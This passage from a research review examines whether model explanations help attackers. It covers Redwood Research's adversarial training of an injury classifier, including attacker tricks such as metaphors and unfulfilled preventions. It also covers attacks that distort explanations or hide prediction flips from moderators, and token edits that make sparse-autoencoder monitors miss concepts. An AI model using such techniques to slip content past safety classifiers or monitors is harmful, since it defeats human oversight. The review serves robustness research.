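It is also unclear whether the edits were equally good in every group. Arora and colleagues rejected submissions that changed the described stay, but no independent readers rated the rest. *RECAST* (Wright et al., 2021), which tested a similar tool on a different task, shows why such ratings matter. In that study, 50 people edited toxic comments, first in a plain text editor and then with a tool that underlined the words that mattered to a BERT classifier, showed a live toxicity score and suggested substitutes. The classifier still flagged 9.9% of the comments edited in the plain editor, but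 only 2.4% of those edited with the tool. Human raters found that both kinds of edit preserved the meaning equally often, but they generally found the comments edited with the tool more toxic.

The tool thus helped people satisfy the classifier without making their comments more civil, which is what someone trying to get abuse past a filter would want. The study can't isolate the effect of the underlining, because the underlining appeared alongside the score and the suggestions, and because everyone used the plain editor first.

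The hotel-review experiment does not appear to have been directly replicated, and human studies are rare in explainable AI generally. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found that 128 (0.7%) reported a human study.

Some researchers now use language models in place of human participants, which is much cheaper. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) shows why these tests can't replace a replication. The language models often matched a classifier's predictions more than 70% of the time when they were given only the task and the class names. They seemed to be solving the classification task themselves, and adding explanations changed their answers little. When Poché and colleagues replaced the class names with neutral labels to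 prevent this, the best-scoring "explanation" only revealed which class each label stood for.

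## Do interactive tools make human attackers faster?

Some people in the hotel-review experiment saw highlights showing which words to change, but they had to think of every replacement themselves. A tool can also suggest replacements and test each one on the classifier before the attacker chooses one. Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, built such a tool and timed people working with and without it.

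### The classifier and the attacks

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt to build a text classifier that almost never misses the content it is meant to detect. A language model is given three sentences of fan fiction and generates a fourth. The classifier rejects the new sentence if it describes an injury to a person or animal, or reveals that an earlier injury was worse than it seemed, and the language model generates another until one passes. Injuries were an arbitrary choice, used to stand in for catastrophic behaviour by a future AI system, where a single failure would be too many.

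The classifier was a DeBERTa model, a relative of BERT with 304 million parameters. It rejects any sentence to which it assigns a probability of injury above about 0.2%, rather than choosing the more probable class. It therefore rejects about 30% of randomly chosen story snippets (three sentences plus a proposed fourth), although only 2.4% contain an injury. These extra rejections do little harm, because the language model can propose another sentence. Readers preferred the filtered sentences to unfiltered ones 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

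Redwood attacked the classifier in three ways and added the results to its training data:

| Attack | Snippets added to training | Share that labellers judged injurious |
|---|---|---|
| People writing without the tool | 1,492 | 46% |
| Automatic paraphrases of their snippets | 12,514 | 21% |
| People rewriting with the tool | 4,904 | 62% |

People without the tool could write anything while watching the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet if they believed it described an injury and its score was below 5%, which was an easier target than the final threshold. GPT-3, a large language model, then paraphrased these snippets, and Redwood kept the paraphrases that the classifier let through. People with the tool started from a snippet that contained an injury and edited it until the score fell below 5%. They had to keep the injury but could change the rest of the story, so their rewrites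 had to preserve the label but not the meaning.

Labellers found an injury in only about a fifth of the paraphrases that passed the classifier (last column of the table). The classifier had made no clear mistake in most cases, so someone has to check the results. Redwood trained on the labellers' verdicts, which avoids the risk of teaching a classifier labels that no longer fit the edited text.

Surge AI, which supplied attackers for the project, found that euphemisms and double negatives didn't work. Metaphors did, such as "wine-colored wetness" for blood. Another successful strategy was to mention something that had to happen to prevent an injury and then write that it didn't happen. In one example, Jackie must press a button before a timer runs out or a crate will crush her legs, and the timer runs out. Strategies like this depend on how sentences fit together, so a person is unlikely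 to find them by replacing one highlighted word at a time.

### Highlights and a menu of tested words

The tool highlights in yellow the words most likely to affect the classifier's score. It ranks them by the size of the gradient with respect to each word's embedding, ignoring the gradient's sign. In the three-word detector of fake reviews, "floor" would be almost as bright as "luxury", although deleting "floor" makes the review look more fake. Daniel Ziegler, who led the project, called the highlights "a rough guide" in the AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*.

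Clicking on a word opens a menu of substitutes. A second language model proposes words that would fit the gap, much as in the BAE attack, and the tool runs the classifier on the snippet with each of them. The menu ranks the candidates by how much they lower the score. The person picks one that lowers it a lot but leaves the injury in place. Redwood needed people for this step because no program, including the classifier itself, could reliably tell whether a rewritten snippet still contained an injury.

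The menu therefore shows the measured effects of real edits, while the highlights only suggest where to click. Ziegler and colleagues published a log of one attack that used the menu. The original snippet describes a man who expects to search "over a hundred bodies" for a survivor.

| Time | Change | Probability of injury |
|---|---|---|
| 3:27 | none | 67% |
| 3:35 | words from the menu, then some tidying by hand | 27% |
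| 3:42 | words from the menu | 6.6% |
| 3:42 | new clause written by hand | 11% |
| 3:46 | words from the menu | 0.59% |
| 3:46 | ending changed by hand | 7.2% |
| 3:48 | words from the menu | 0.34% |
| 3:49 | a phrase shortened by hand | 0.26% |
| 3:50 | both | 0.2% |

Words from the menu lowered the score sharply every time, while two of the three edits made only by hand raised it. The text now described the bodies as "mummified" and "rotting", and the surrounding sentence barely made sense. This is a single attack, and the researchers chose which steps to show. The log also doesn't record whether the highlights influenced which words the attacker clicked.

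### How much time the tool saves

Redwood measured the time per successful attack by dividing the total time people spent by the number of rewrites that other people confirmed as injurious. The figures therefore include time spent on failed attempts.

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| After adversarial training | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

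The tool made people about 1.5 times as fast against the original classifier and 1.7 times as fast against the retrained one. This is a useful gain but much smaller than the tenfold speed-up reported in the first version of the paper. That figure came from an informal test with one contractor, who produced a successful rewrite every 20 minutes with the tool and one in 3.5 hours without it. One success is too few to estimate a rate reliably. If successes come at random, the result is compatible with a true rate of one every 38 minutes, which would make the tool about twice as fast.

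Practice can also distort such comparisons. In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* (2022), a person working alone never fooled a question-answering model in the first session, but did so in 44%, 50% and 61% of attempts in the next three. If people try one version of a tool after another, some of the later version's apparent benefit may come from experience. Ziegler and colleagues reduced this problem in their comparison of classifiers by giving each contractor one classifier per day, in random order.

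The time saved can't be credited to explanations, because Redwood never tested the highlights and the menu separately. The informal test doesn't separate them either, because both appear in the same panel and removing it would have removed both. A proper test would need four groups: neither aid, only highlights, only the menu, and both.

The menu alone could plausibly account for the whole gain, because it finds a replacement and measures its effect, which otherwise takes several attempts by hand. The highlights would then mainly keep users from clicking on words that don't matter, just as ranking words mostly reduced the number of edits in automated attacks.

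### Quiz questions written with highlights

In an older project, *Trick Me If You Can*, Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) gave people highlights but no menu. They asked trivia enthusiasts to write Quizbowl questions that people could answer but computers could not. In Quizbowl, two teams listen to a paragraph of clues that get steadily easier, and the first team to know the answer interrupts.

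The writers attacked either a search engine that matches words with stored text, or a neural network that chooses from a fixed list of answers and so works as a classifier. They had no time limit. As they wrote, the screen showed the system's five best guesses, the point at which it first had the right answer, and the words that mattered most to its prediction. For the search engine, these were words that matched its stored text, and for the network, they were identified by scores computed from gradients.

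In all, 115 people wrote 1,213 questions, 807 against the search engine and 406 against the neural network. Another neural network, which the writers never saw, answered 54.1% of ordinary questions correctly but only 32.4% of those written against the search engine. Studio Ousia's system, then the strongest at Quizbowl, had beaten a team of experts 475 to 200 on ordinary questions. On the new questions it lost 300 to 30 to a comparable team.

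The new questions were not harder for humans. In a test with 60 questions of each kind, human players got 89.7% of the new ones right and 84.2% of the ordinary ones, a difference that could easily be chance. They also answered the new ones earlier.

The editing logs show that the highlights helped in some cases but not others. One writer's question about conic sections mentioned an ellipse and a parabola, and the search engine's highlights marked both words. The writer replaced the phrase containing them with a formula, and the answer changed to "sphere". Another writer kept changing the words highlighted for the neural network, failed to fool it, and gave up.

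Much of what the writers did required no highlights. In a question about Brahms, the system recognised the words "Variations on a Theme", so the writer gave the title in German. To find this weakness, the writer only needed to see when the correct guess appeared. Several writers said the most useful feature was learning which clues were "stock" clues that the system already knew. In a sample of 100 questions, 38% paraphrased familiar clues, 25% required several steps of reasoning, and 26% contained clues that the systems had never seen, which a knowledgeable writer could add without help from the screen.

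Wallace and colleagues don't describe a group that wrote without highlights, and they don't report how long the questions took to write. The fall in accuracy therefore shows what experts can do with live feedback from a model, but not what the highlights contributed or whether they saved time.

The film-review data that Mozes and colleagues analysed also lacked such a group, but Arora and colleagues included one. They found that popular local explanations gave people no lasting advantage in attacking BERT, while attributions from a linear student model did give one. So whether explanations help attackers who have no menu depends on how the explanations are produced.

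### What training on the attacks achieved

After training on all three kinds of attack, Redwood's classifier took about twice as long to fool, with or without the tool. It also caught most of the snippets that had fooled earlier versions. Snippets that fooled the final version worked nearly as well on earlier versions, which suggests training fixed some faults without creating many new ones.

Training made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. Of the 2,447 test snippets with injuries, the classifier missed two before training and two after. Ziegler and colleagues estimate that 0.003% of the sentences passing the original classifier contained an injury, compared with 0.002% for the final one. The margins of error are far too wide to show an improvement, since halving the miss rate would have removed only one miss.

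The classifier scored almost perfectly on ordinary text but still had failures that a person could find in 13 minutes. Most of these failures were borderline. In one, a character says that someone else made something look easy the day before, and the reader has to infer from the context that this was slitting a throat. Two labellers disagreed on 10.2% of the adversarial snippets in the test data, compared with 0.4% of the ordinary ones. The attackers were told to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury, so they had reason to write injuries that were barely recognisable.

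In a September 2022 reassessment, Redwood Research said the tone of its original announcement had been too positive. A member of the team had used the tool to find a blatant failure in about 40 minutes, a sentence that begins "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly" and continues with a strange list of boats and patrol vehicles. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of containing an injury, low enough to pass. Redwood guesses that the tool speeds up the search for blatant failures much more than for borderline ones, but it did not measure this.

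Redwood also suspects that much of the gain in robustness came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the attacks. Snippets built from menu suggestions often contain odd words and twisted grammar. A classifier that learns to flag such writing will be harder to fool with the same tool, even if it is no better at identifying injuries. The doubling of the time needed to attack without the tool doesn't rule this out, since the training data included attacks made that way too.

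The classifier also learned only a limited amount. With an ordinary threshold of 50%, it would have passed more than 99% of the tool-assisted rewrites in the validation data, although labellers found injuries in most of them. Training had raised the probabilities of injury it assigned enough to matter at a threshold of 0.2%, but not enough for it to identify the injuries with any confidence. Redwood blames this partly on the small size of the model and the adversarial dataset.

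*Models in the Loop* (2021) similarly found that, for question answering, training on questions people had written to beat a model helped most on other adversarial questions and slightly lowered performance on standard ones. It also helped with questions from other domains, so such training can teach a model more than the style of one attack.

Redwood thinks rewarding attackers for blatant failures and retraining the classifier more often would have worked better. It updated the model only once while people were attacking with the tool, and many attackers found a simple trick and kept using it. More frequent retraining would have made old tricks stop working sooner, so attackers would have had to look for different faults. Eventually, only attacks that looked like ordinary stories would have passed, and the classifier could no longer have relied on their style.

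## Why can an explanation miss what an edit reveals?

The highlights in Redwood's tool were only estimates of which words mattered. Such estimates can be badly wrong about the effect of an edit even when they are calculated correctly. This problem doesn't show up for deletions in the three-word detector of fake reviews, because that detector adds up one weight per word. Real classifiers respond to combinations of words, and a slightly more complex detector can illustrate the errors that result.

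### Two words that do the same job

Suppose a detector starts from a score of −1 and adds 3 if a review contains "luxury" or "elegant". It adds 3 only once, even if both words occur. For the review "An elegant lobby and a luxury room", deletions have these effects:

| Words deleted | Score | P(fake) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 0.88 |
| elegant | 2 | 0.88 |
| luxury | 2 | 0.88 |
| both | −1 | 0.27 |

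Neither single deletion changes the score, so leave-one-out saliency gives both words an attribution of zero, although the detector responds to nothing else.

Shapley values average over the orders in which the words can be added. Whichever word comes first raises the score by 3 and the other adds nothing, so each gets (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5. Based on these values, deleting "luxury" should lower the score to 0.5 and the probability to 0.62, but the probability stays at 0.88. LIME's weights fall somewhere between 0 and 1.5, depending on how much its fit counts the copy that lacks both words.

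No other pair of word scores would solve this, because an additive explanation has to predict the effect of deleting both words by summing the effects of deleting each. Here, deleting either word alone has no effect, but deleting both has an effect of −3. Leave-one-out is right about the single deletions, but an attacker needs the effect of the double deletion, which Shapley values get right. If the detector ignores the new words, replacing both to get "A stylish lobby and a high-end room" lowers the probability to 0.27.

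A greedy attack such as TextFooler would probably miss this edit. It would rank "luxury" no higher than "lobby", and replacing either word alone would achieve nothing. Deleting words in pairs would expose the weakness, but a 200-word review has 19,900 pairs. If the weakness depended on three words, the search would have to cover more than 1.3 million triples.

Redundancy also makes explanations unstable when a developer retrains a model. If "luxury" and "elegant" nearly always occur together in the training data, one training run may produce a detector that relies mostly on "luxury", and the next an equally accurate one that relies mostly on "elegant". *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can then be faithful to each model, stay the same across models, and always place one of the two words above the other. The two detectors require opposite rankings, so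 a ranking that stays the same is wrong about at least one of them. The core argument has been verified in Lean, a proof-checking language.

### A slope of zero

Gradients can fail on a single word. Let one number $e$ stand for the embedding of the word at some position in the review, and let the score be

$$s = 3 - e^2$$

The current word has $e = 0$, so the score is 3 and the probability of "fake" is 0.95. The slope of the score, $-2e$, is zero here, so gradient saliency gives the word an attribution of zero. But replacing the word with one that has $e = 2$ lowers the score to −1 and the probability to 0.27.

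A substitute at $e = 0.1$ would lower the score by only 0.01, but the nearest usable synonym may be much further away. HotFlip relies on the slope, so it would estimate that every substitute has no effect.

Integrated gradients can avoid this failure, depending on the baseline. With a baseline at $e = 2$, the attribution is 4, which equals the difference between the two scores. With a baseline at $e = 1$ it is 1, and with the usual all-zero embedding it is 0, because the word's own embedding is zero. Leave-one-out also gives zero if the software deletes a word by setting its embedding to zero. Several methods can therefore score a word as irrelevant even though querying the model once with the word replaced would show that it matters.

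One remedy is to choose a baseline that suits the question. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) describes Shapley values whose baseline is a set of counterfactuals, inputs for which the model gives a different outcome. On three public datasets, these values were a better guide than existing attribution methods to overturning an unfavourable decision. But building such a baseline requires first finding inputs that the model treats differently, which is much of an attacker's work.

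### Deleting a word is a different question from replacing it

Deleting a word does not always show how a classifier would respond if the word were replaced. *Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a classifier that decides whether two questions are duplicates. The classifier was 98.2% confident that "How can I help a friend experiencing serious depression?" and "How do I help a friend who is in depression?" were duplicates. SHAP gave "friend" in the second question a low weight, but changing it to "woman" flipped the prediction. Changing "in depression", which had a high weight, to "suicidal" did not flip it.

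SHAP and LIME estimate their scores by masking words. Deleting "friend" leaves "How do I help a who is in depression?", a sentence that hardly anyone writes and that probably never appeared in the classifier's training data. The classifier's output may depend on the broken grammar as much as on the missing word. Many of the masked copies these methods use lack several words and are even further from normal English.

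Replacing "friend" with "woman" flipped the prediction, but this is not clearly a fault, since a question about helping a woman arguably differs from one about helping a friend. A better candidate for a fault is the edit that replaced "help" with "find". The classifier still labeled the questions duplicates, although finding a depressed friend is very different from helping one.

Wu and colleagues also tested the effect of adding words on a classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Given that a woman is holding a baby by a window, the classifier correctly labelled "This woman is looking out the window" neutral, meaning neither implied nor ruled out. Changing "is looking" to "isn't looking" wrongly switched the label to "contradiction", but changing it to "is not looking" left the label correct.

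That contrast was specific to the example. Across 895 neutral cases, the two forms of "not" each switched the label to "contradiction" about 43% of the time. Replacing a word such as "this" or "a" with "no" did so 92.8% of the time. Some of these switches were correct, but many were not. A single edit shows how the classifier treats one text, but the general pattern it suggests may not hold for other texts.

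### People who had seen SHAP and tried their own edits

Wu and colleagues also tested whether experienced users notice such behaviour without help. Their tool, Polyjuice, is a version of the language model GPT-2 that rewrites sentences, for example by negating them or changing one phrase. The 13 participants were graduate students who had worked with model explanations. In each round they saw a pair of questions, the duplicate classifier's prediction and the SHAP weights. They could then write up to ten edits of their own and see the classifier's prediction for each, and they wrote six on average.

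Finally, they predicted the classifier's output for six new edits. Two were random rewrites by Polyjuice, and two came from other graduate students, who had looked for edits that would be surprising given the SHAP weights. The last two were Polyjuice rewrites that a program had selected because they contradicted SHAP, either by changing words with low weights and shifting the prediction a lot, or by changing words with high weights and shifting it little.

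Participants got 45% (±6 points) of these selected edits wrong, only slightly better than guessing. An independent rater judged that 95% of the edits could have come from a native speaker, compared with 85% of those the graduate students had written. The students had needed 1.5 to 2 hours to find surprising edits for just 20 examples.

The 45% does not measure how often SHAP misleads people, because the program chose edits on which SHAP was wrong. Every participant also saw the SHAP weights, so the study can't show whether people would have made fewer mistakes without them. It does show that letting people make six edits of their own is not enough to expose these cases.

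Part of the reason may be that people focused on words with high SHAP weights. In 84% of their own edits, they changed words from the top 15%, and so learned little about the rest. This concentration was stronger than in the hotel-review experiment. People also drew wrong conclusions from edits they had tried. One participant replaced "help" with "play with", saw the prediction change to "not duplicate", and assumed that "find" would have the same effect.

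Polyjuice can also miss a classifier's weakness if that weakness appears only after an edit Polyjuice never proposes. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, notes that Polyjuice generates edits without using the classifier, which serves only to filter them afterwards.

### A theorem about SHAP and integrated gradients

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that no formula with two popular properties can guarantee right answers about edits, so switching to another formula with those properties may not avoid these failures.

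One property is completeness, which the opening section introduced for integrated gradients. In the theorem, the baseline $\mu$ can be a single reference input or a distribution of them, so completeness for a model $f$ and an input $x$ means:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}[f(X)]$$

The other property, linearity, applies when the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$. Each feature must get the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients under mild smoothness conditions. Plain gradients, LIME and leave-one-out do not have both. In the example with "luxury" and "elegant", leave-one-out gave attributions that sum to 0, but completeness requires a sum of 3.

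The theorem concerns what happens when one feature $x_j$ changes by up to $\delta$ in either direction while the others stay fixed. The user has two candidate answers, $g_0$ and $g_1$. For example, $g_0$ could be that the output rises with the feature, and $g_1$ that it falls. The user looks at the attributions for $x$ and picks one by any rule, including a random one.

The rule's specificity is its lowest probability of correctly picking $g_0$, taken over all models in the class that behave like $g_0$. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability of correctly picking $g_1$, over all models that behave like $g_1$. For every pair of candidate answers and every rule, a complete and linear method gives

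$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Someone who ignores the model and tosses a fair coin gets 0.5 for both and so reaches this limit. In this sense, the attributions are no better than random guessing.

The result requires a feature that varies continuously, a baseline with some weight outside the range of $\pm\delta$, and what Bilodeau and colleagues call a moderately rich class of models. The class must contain every model that follows the candidate answer inside the range and consists of two linear pieces outside it. Ordinary neural networks easily meet this condition for simple candidate answers such as rising or falling. The attributions do identify the behaviour of linear models, which don't meet the condition.

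A case with one feature shows how the proof works. Let the feature's current value be 0, the range ±1 and the baseline a single point at 2. Inside the range, model A outputs $x$, so it rises, and model B outputs $-x$, so it falls. Between 1 and 2, each model follows a straight line to 0, A from 1 and B from −1. Both models then output 0 at the input and at the baseline, so by completeness both attributions are zero. If both lines ended at −5 instead, both attributions would be 5.

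A rule that uses only the attribution must treat A and B alike. If it predicts "falls" with probability $p$, it is right about B with probability $p$ and right about A with probability $1 - p$, so the two probabilities of being right sum to 1. With more features, linearity allows the same construction one feature at a time.

The theorem is strong because, for any difference the user wants to detect, some pair of models differs in exactly that way and still gets the same attribution. It would be unsurprising if the theorem showed only that some pair of different models gets the same attribution, since any summary of a model gives the same value for some such pair.

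### What follows for finding shortcuts

A positive attribution therefore does not guarantee that increasing a feature will increase the output, and an attribution of zero does not guarantee that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied clinical trials and concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

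The theorem also applies to shortcuts, such as a medical classifier's possible reliance on a watermark in the corner of an X-ray. Under $g_0$, the output stays the same when the watermark's pixels change; under $g_1$, it changes by at least some amount $\varepsilon$. Low attributions for the watermark therefore do not rule out that the classifier uses it. Tests with planted shortcuts are needed to see how often low attributions are misleading in trained models.

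The plain gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature, but only for small enough changes. Complete and linear methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients are not reliable even for those, because their attributions also depend on how the model behaves at the baseline, which may be far from the input. This dependence helped in the example with $s = 3 - e^2$, where the baseline could reveal an effect that the gradient missed.

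The failures also occur outside contrived models. Bilodeau and colleagues consider the simple family $f(x) = ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a bell curve. For some baselines, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs at least a quarter of the time. Their proof assumes that the baseline's average is zero, but their statement of the result omits this condition.

They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets (of wines or credit applications, for instance) and three image datasets. They used explanation methods to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output more, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

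*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) reports a user study in which crowdworkers, 20 per group, reasoned about how changing a feature would affect a model's prediction. Those who saw SHAP explanations were right 41.4% of the time, no better than guessing. Those who saw no explanation also did no better than guessing, but some of those who saw LIME explanations reached high accuracy.

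### What repeated queries can do

A user who can run the model can simply change the feature and look. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a test that tries $n$ random values within the range and reports an effect only if it sees one. It never raises a false alarm. If the output cannot change faster than $L$ times the change in the feature, the probability of detecting a real effect of size $\varepsilon$ is

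$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, an effect of 0.01 and a range of 0.05, five queries detect the effect 92% of the time. The number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of features that change together. Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 for ten features.

Text is easier in one respect, because each word has a limited number of plausible substitutes. If there are 50, then 50 queries are enough to measure the effect of each one in this particular text, with no assumption about how fast the output can change. But the number of queries needed to test every combination still grows exponentially with the number of words replaced. Attributions are still useful for choosing which combinations to try first, provided someone then measures the result.

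### What the theorem leaves open

The guarantee has to hold for every model in the class, and the models for which it fails may be rare among networks trained on real data. The experiments make this possibility less reassuring, but none of them used text.

The theorem also assumes continuous features, whereas words are discrete. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the proof to extend to discrete features that can take more than a few values, which might cover a choice among many substitutes. For deletion, a word has only two values, present or absent. If the words don't interact and the baseline is a text without them, completeness and linearity then make each attribution exactly equal to the effect of deleting the word, as in the three-word detector. The risk that an attribution misrepresents a deletion's effect therefore comes from interactions between words, such as the one between "luxury"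 and "elegant".

The theorem also assumes that the user sees only the attributions for one input. Participants in the hotel-review experiment also saw how the classifier responded to their edits, so the theorem does not conflict with the finding that integrated gradients helped them while it was visible. The highlights only had to help participants choose edits to try, because they could see from the classifier's response which ones worked.

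### Changing the explanation but not the prediction

The explanations described so far went wrong by accident, but an attacker can also cause this deliberately. In *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022) present TextExplanationFooler, an attack that replaces words to change the attributions as much as possible without changing the predicted class. They tested it on five datasets and six kinds of classifier, with explanations from gradient saliency, integrated gradients and attention weights. Attention weights are numbers inside many language models that control how strongly the model draws on each word.

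The attack changed the attributions much more than random synonym swaps did, for every combination of dataset, classifier and explanation method. In one news item about a military base, replacing three words reduced the correlation between the old and new attributions to −0.07. The classifier still classified the item as world news, and its confidence fell only from 0.99 to 0.97. In a film review, the correlation dropped to 0.18.

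Some of these edits change the meaning. The one in the news item replaced Rumsfeld with Clinton. The edited texts mostly scored above 0.7 for similarity to the original on the Universal Sentence Encoder, a much lower standard than the strict filter of Morris and colleagues. A follow-up paper, *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2022), accounts for how noticeable an edit is when measuring the change in the explanation. Its stronger attack changed explanations more and produced more fluent text.

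Ivankay and colleagues see the results as evidence that the explanations are unfaithful, because they assume that similar texts with the same prediction should get similar explanations. That assumption fails for the detector that looks for "luxury" or "elegant". Changing "elegant" to "stylish" leaves the probability at 0.88, but the Shapley value of "luxury" rises from 1.5 to 3 and its leave-one-out score from 0 to 3. Both increases are correct, since the prediction now depends on "luxury" alone. A researcher would have to edit the highlighted words in both texts and compare the effects to tell a faulty explanation from a real change in what the model relies on.

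The attack is a practical problem either way, because a person who controls the wording of a text can influence which words a reviewer sees highlighted without changing the label, which might attract attention. The attacker doesn't need access to the system, since edits made for one classifier also disturbed the explanations of others, though less strongly.

In a control experiment, randomly choosing which words to replace weakened the attack only slightly, while randomly choosing the synonyms weakened it a lot. Ordinary attacks that tried words in random order gave similar results.

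### Changing the prediction but not the explanation

*Attacking interpretable NLP systems* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhmed and colleagues, 2025) presents AdvChar, an attack that changes individual characters to flip the prediction while trying to keep the explanation's ranking of important words the same. A moderator who checks the highlighted words is meant to see nothing unusual. The attack has access to the classifier's label and explanation but not its weights.

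Across seven models, three datasets and three explanation methods (SHAP, LIME and gradient saliency), the attack flipped between 45% and 81% of predictions, typically by changing two to four characters. The overlap between the explanations before and after the attack was mostly between 0.57 and 0.81, where 1 means identical. With TextBugger, an older attack that ignores explanations, the overlap was only 0.28 to 0.36 on film reviews.

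In some settings, keeping the explanation similar meant flipping fewer predictions. On film reviews with SHAP as the explanation, TextBugger flipped more predictions than AdvChar for five of the seven models, although it changed several times as many characters.

An explanation can be faithful even if its highlights look similar before and after the prediction flips. In the three-word detector, changing "My husband and I" to "We" flips the prediction from "fake" to "genuine", while "luxury" and "floor" keep their weights of 0.9 and −0.8. A text near the decision boundary can cross it with hardly any change in what influences the prediction. Familiar-looking highlights therefore don't show that the prediction is right.

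A second explanation method often gave a different result. When the attack preserved LIME's explanation of BERT on film reviews, the overlap between the explanations of the original and edited texts was above 0.70 under LIME but only 0.12 under SHAP. A moderator couldn't make this comparison, because they never see the original text. Disagreement between SHAP and LIME on the edited text alone would be weak evidence of an attack, since the two can also disagree about ordinary texts.

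### Concepts inside a language model

A newer kind of explanation describes what happens inside the model instead of scoring words. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that converts a language model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) into a short list of active "concepts". Researchers label many of these concepts in plain English. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) tests how stable the lists are when one token (a word or part of a word) changes.

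The attacks targeted autoencoders for three open models, two of Google's Gemma 2 models and one Llama 3 model. In the main experiment, on the larger Gemma model, a well-chosen token left only about 20% to 30% of the original concepts on the list. Other tokens nearly doubled the overlap with the concepts of an unrelated text. The attack could also switch off about 90% of the individual concepts it targeted.

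Ordinary edits did less damage. When GPT-4.1-mini replaced one word with a synonym, between 66% and 73% of the concepts stayed on the list, and the individual concepts the researchers were tracking did not switch on or off.

Li and colleagues tested whether the attacks had changed how the language model itself represented the text. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the model's activations, each to detect one broad property, such as whether a request was harmful or whether a headline was about business. After the attacks, the probes' miss rates rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, and usually by less than 2.5. The researchers conclude that the attacks hardly affected the model's internal representation.

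An autoencoder computes its concepts only from the activations, so if the concepts changed, the activations must have changed too. The probes show only that the one broad property each could detect survived, and finer distinctions may have been lost. Some of the new concepts could even accurately describe what the inserted token added. Li and colleagues don't regard their results as a verdict against sparse autoencoders and suggest looking for ways to separate the reliable concepts from the noise. Until such methods exist, a monitor that triggers on a particular concept could miss a harmful request because of one odd word, even though a probe on the same activations would still detect it.

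## Can a language model say which edit would change its own answer?

Attributions and lists of concepts come from a separate method applied to a classifier. A large language model that classifies a text can also explain its answer in plain words. The most useful explanation for an attacker or a developer is an edit that would change the answer, because they can check it by querying the model once more with the edited text.

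*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, by Kalyvas and colleagues, illustrates the test with a film review. A model first labels "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" as negative. The researchers then tell it to change the review as little as possible so that the label becomes positive, and it writes "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising." Finally, the model classifies the new review without seeing the earlier conversation. If it answers "positive", the edit has flipped the prediction.

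This flip comes from a counterfactual edit. It doesn't reveal a fault, since the new review really is positive. The test measures whether the model can predict its own answer, but this example is weak evidence of that, because anyone can guess that a classifier will label praise positive. To show that it can locate its own decision boundary, a model has to find a small edit that only just crosses it.

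Results depend heavily on whether a model can see the earlier conversation when it answers its edited text. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested seven open models with and without that conversation. One task was to rewrite a school maths problem so that the model's answer became a given number. Llama 70B, aiming for 25, changed a starting weight from 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to its new problem is 22, and its own answer was 26. In a fresh context, the seven models hit the target on 0% to 13% of the problems. When they could see the conversation, they hit it on 17% to 86%, perhaps because they could copy the target number. On sentences from film reviews, however, a DeepSeek model's flip rate fell from 92% to 54% when it could see the conversation.

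### Edits that overshoot or fall short

For ordinary text, nobody knows the smallest successful edit, because there are too many candidates to try. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided this problem by using tasks with few possible inputs. In one, a model read a person's age and education and predicted whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. With 80 ages and 24 levels of education, there were only 1,920 possible people, so the researchers had the model classify them all. This gave them the complete decision boundary and, for each person, the nearest case with the opposite answer. The other two tasks, on house prices and heart disease, used four features each.

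The researchers first asked seven models for an edit that would change their answer. On the income task, the edits did so 97.1% of the time on average, a rate the paper calls validity. Validity fell to 36.3% when the researchers asked for the smallest such edit. Across all three tasks, the models found an exact minimal edit in 2.9% of cases with the first request and 14.9% with the second. No model found one in more than 32% of cases on any task.

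OpenAI's o3 shows both kinds of failure. With no limit on the size of the edit, it flipped its answer every time but overshot the boundary by an average of 16% of the dataset's span for income, 42% for house prices and 50% for heart disease, where 100% is the distance from one extreme of the dataset to the other. Asked to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, o3 in 46% of cases proposed the largest house available, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. This edit changes the prediction but doesn't show how large a house has to be for the prediction to change. When o3 had to make the smallest edit, only about 40% of its edits succeeded, though those overshot by just 1% to 2%.

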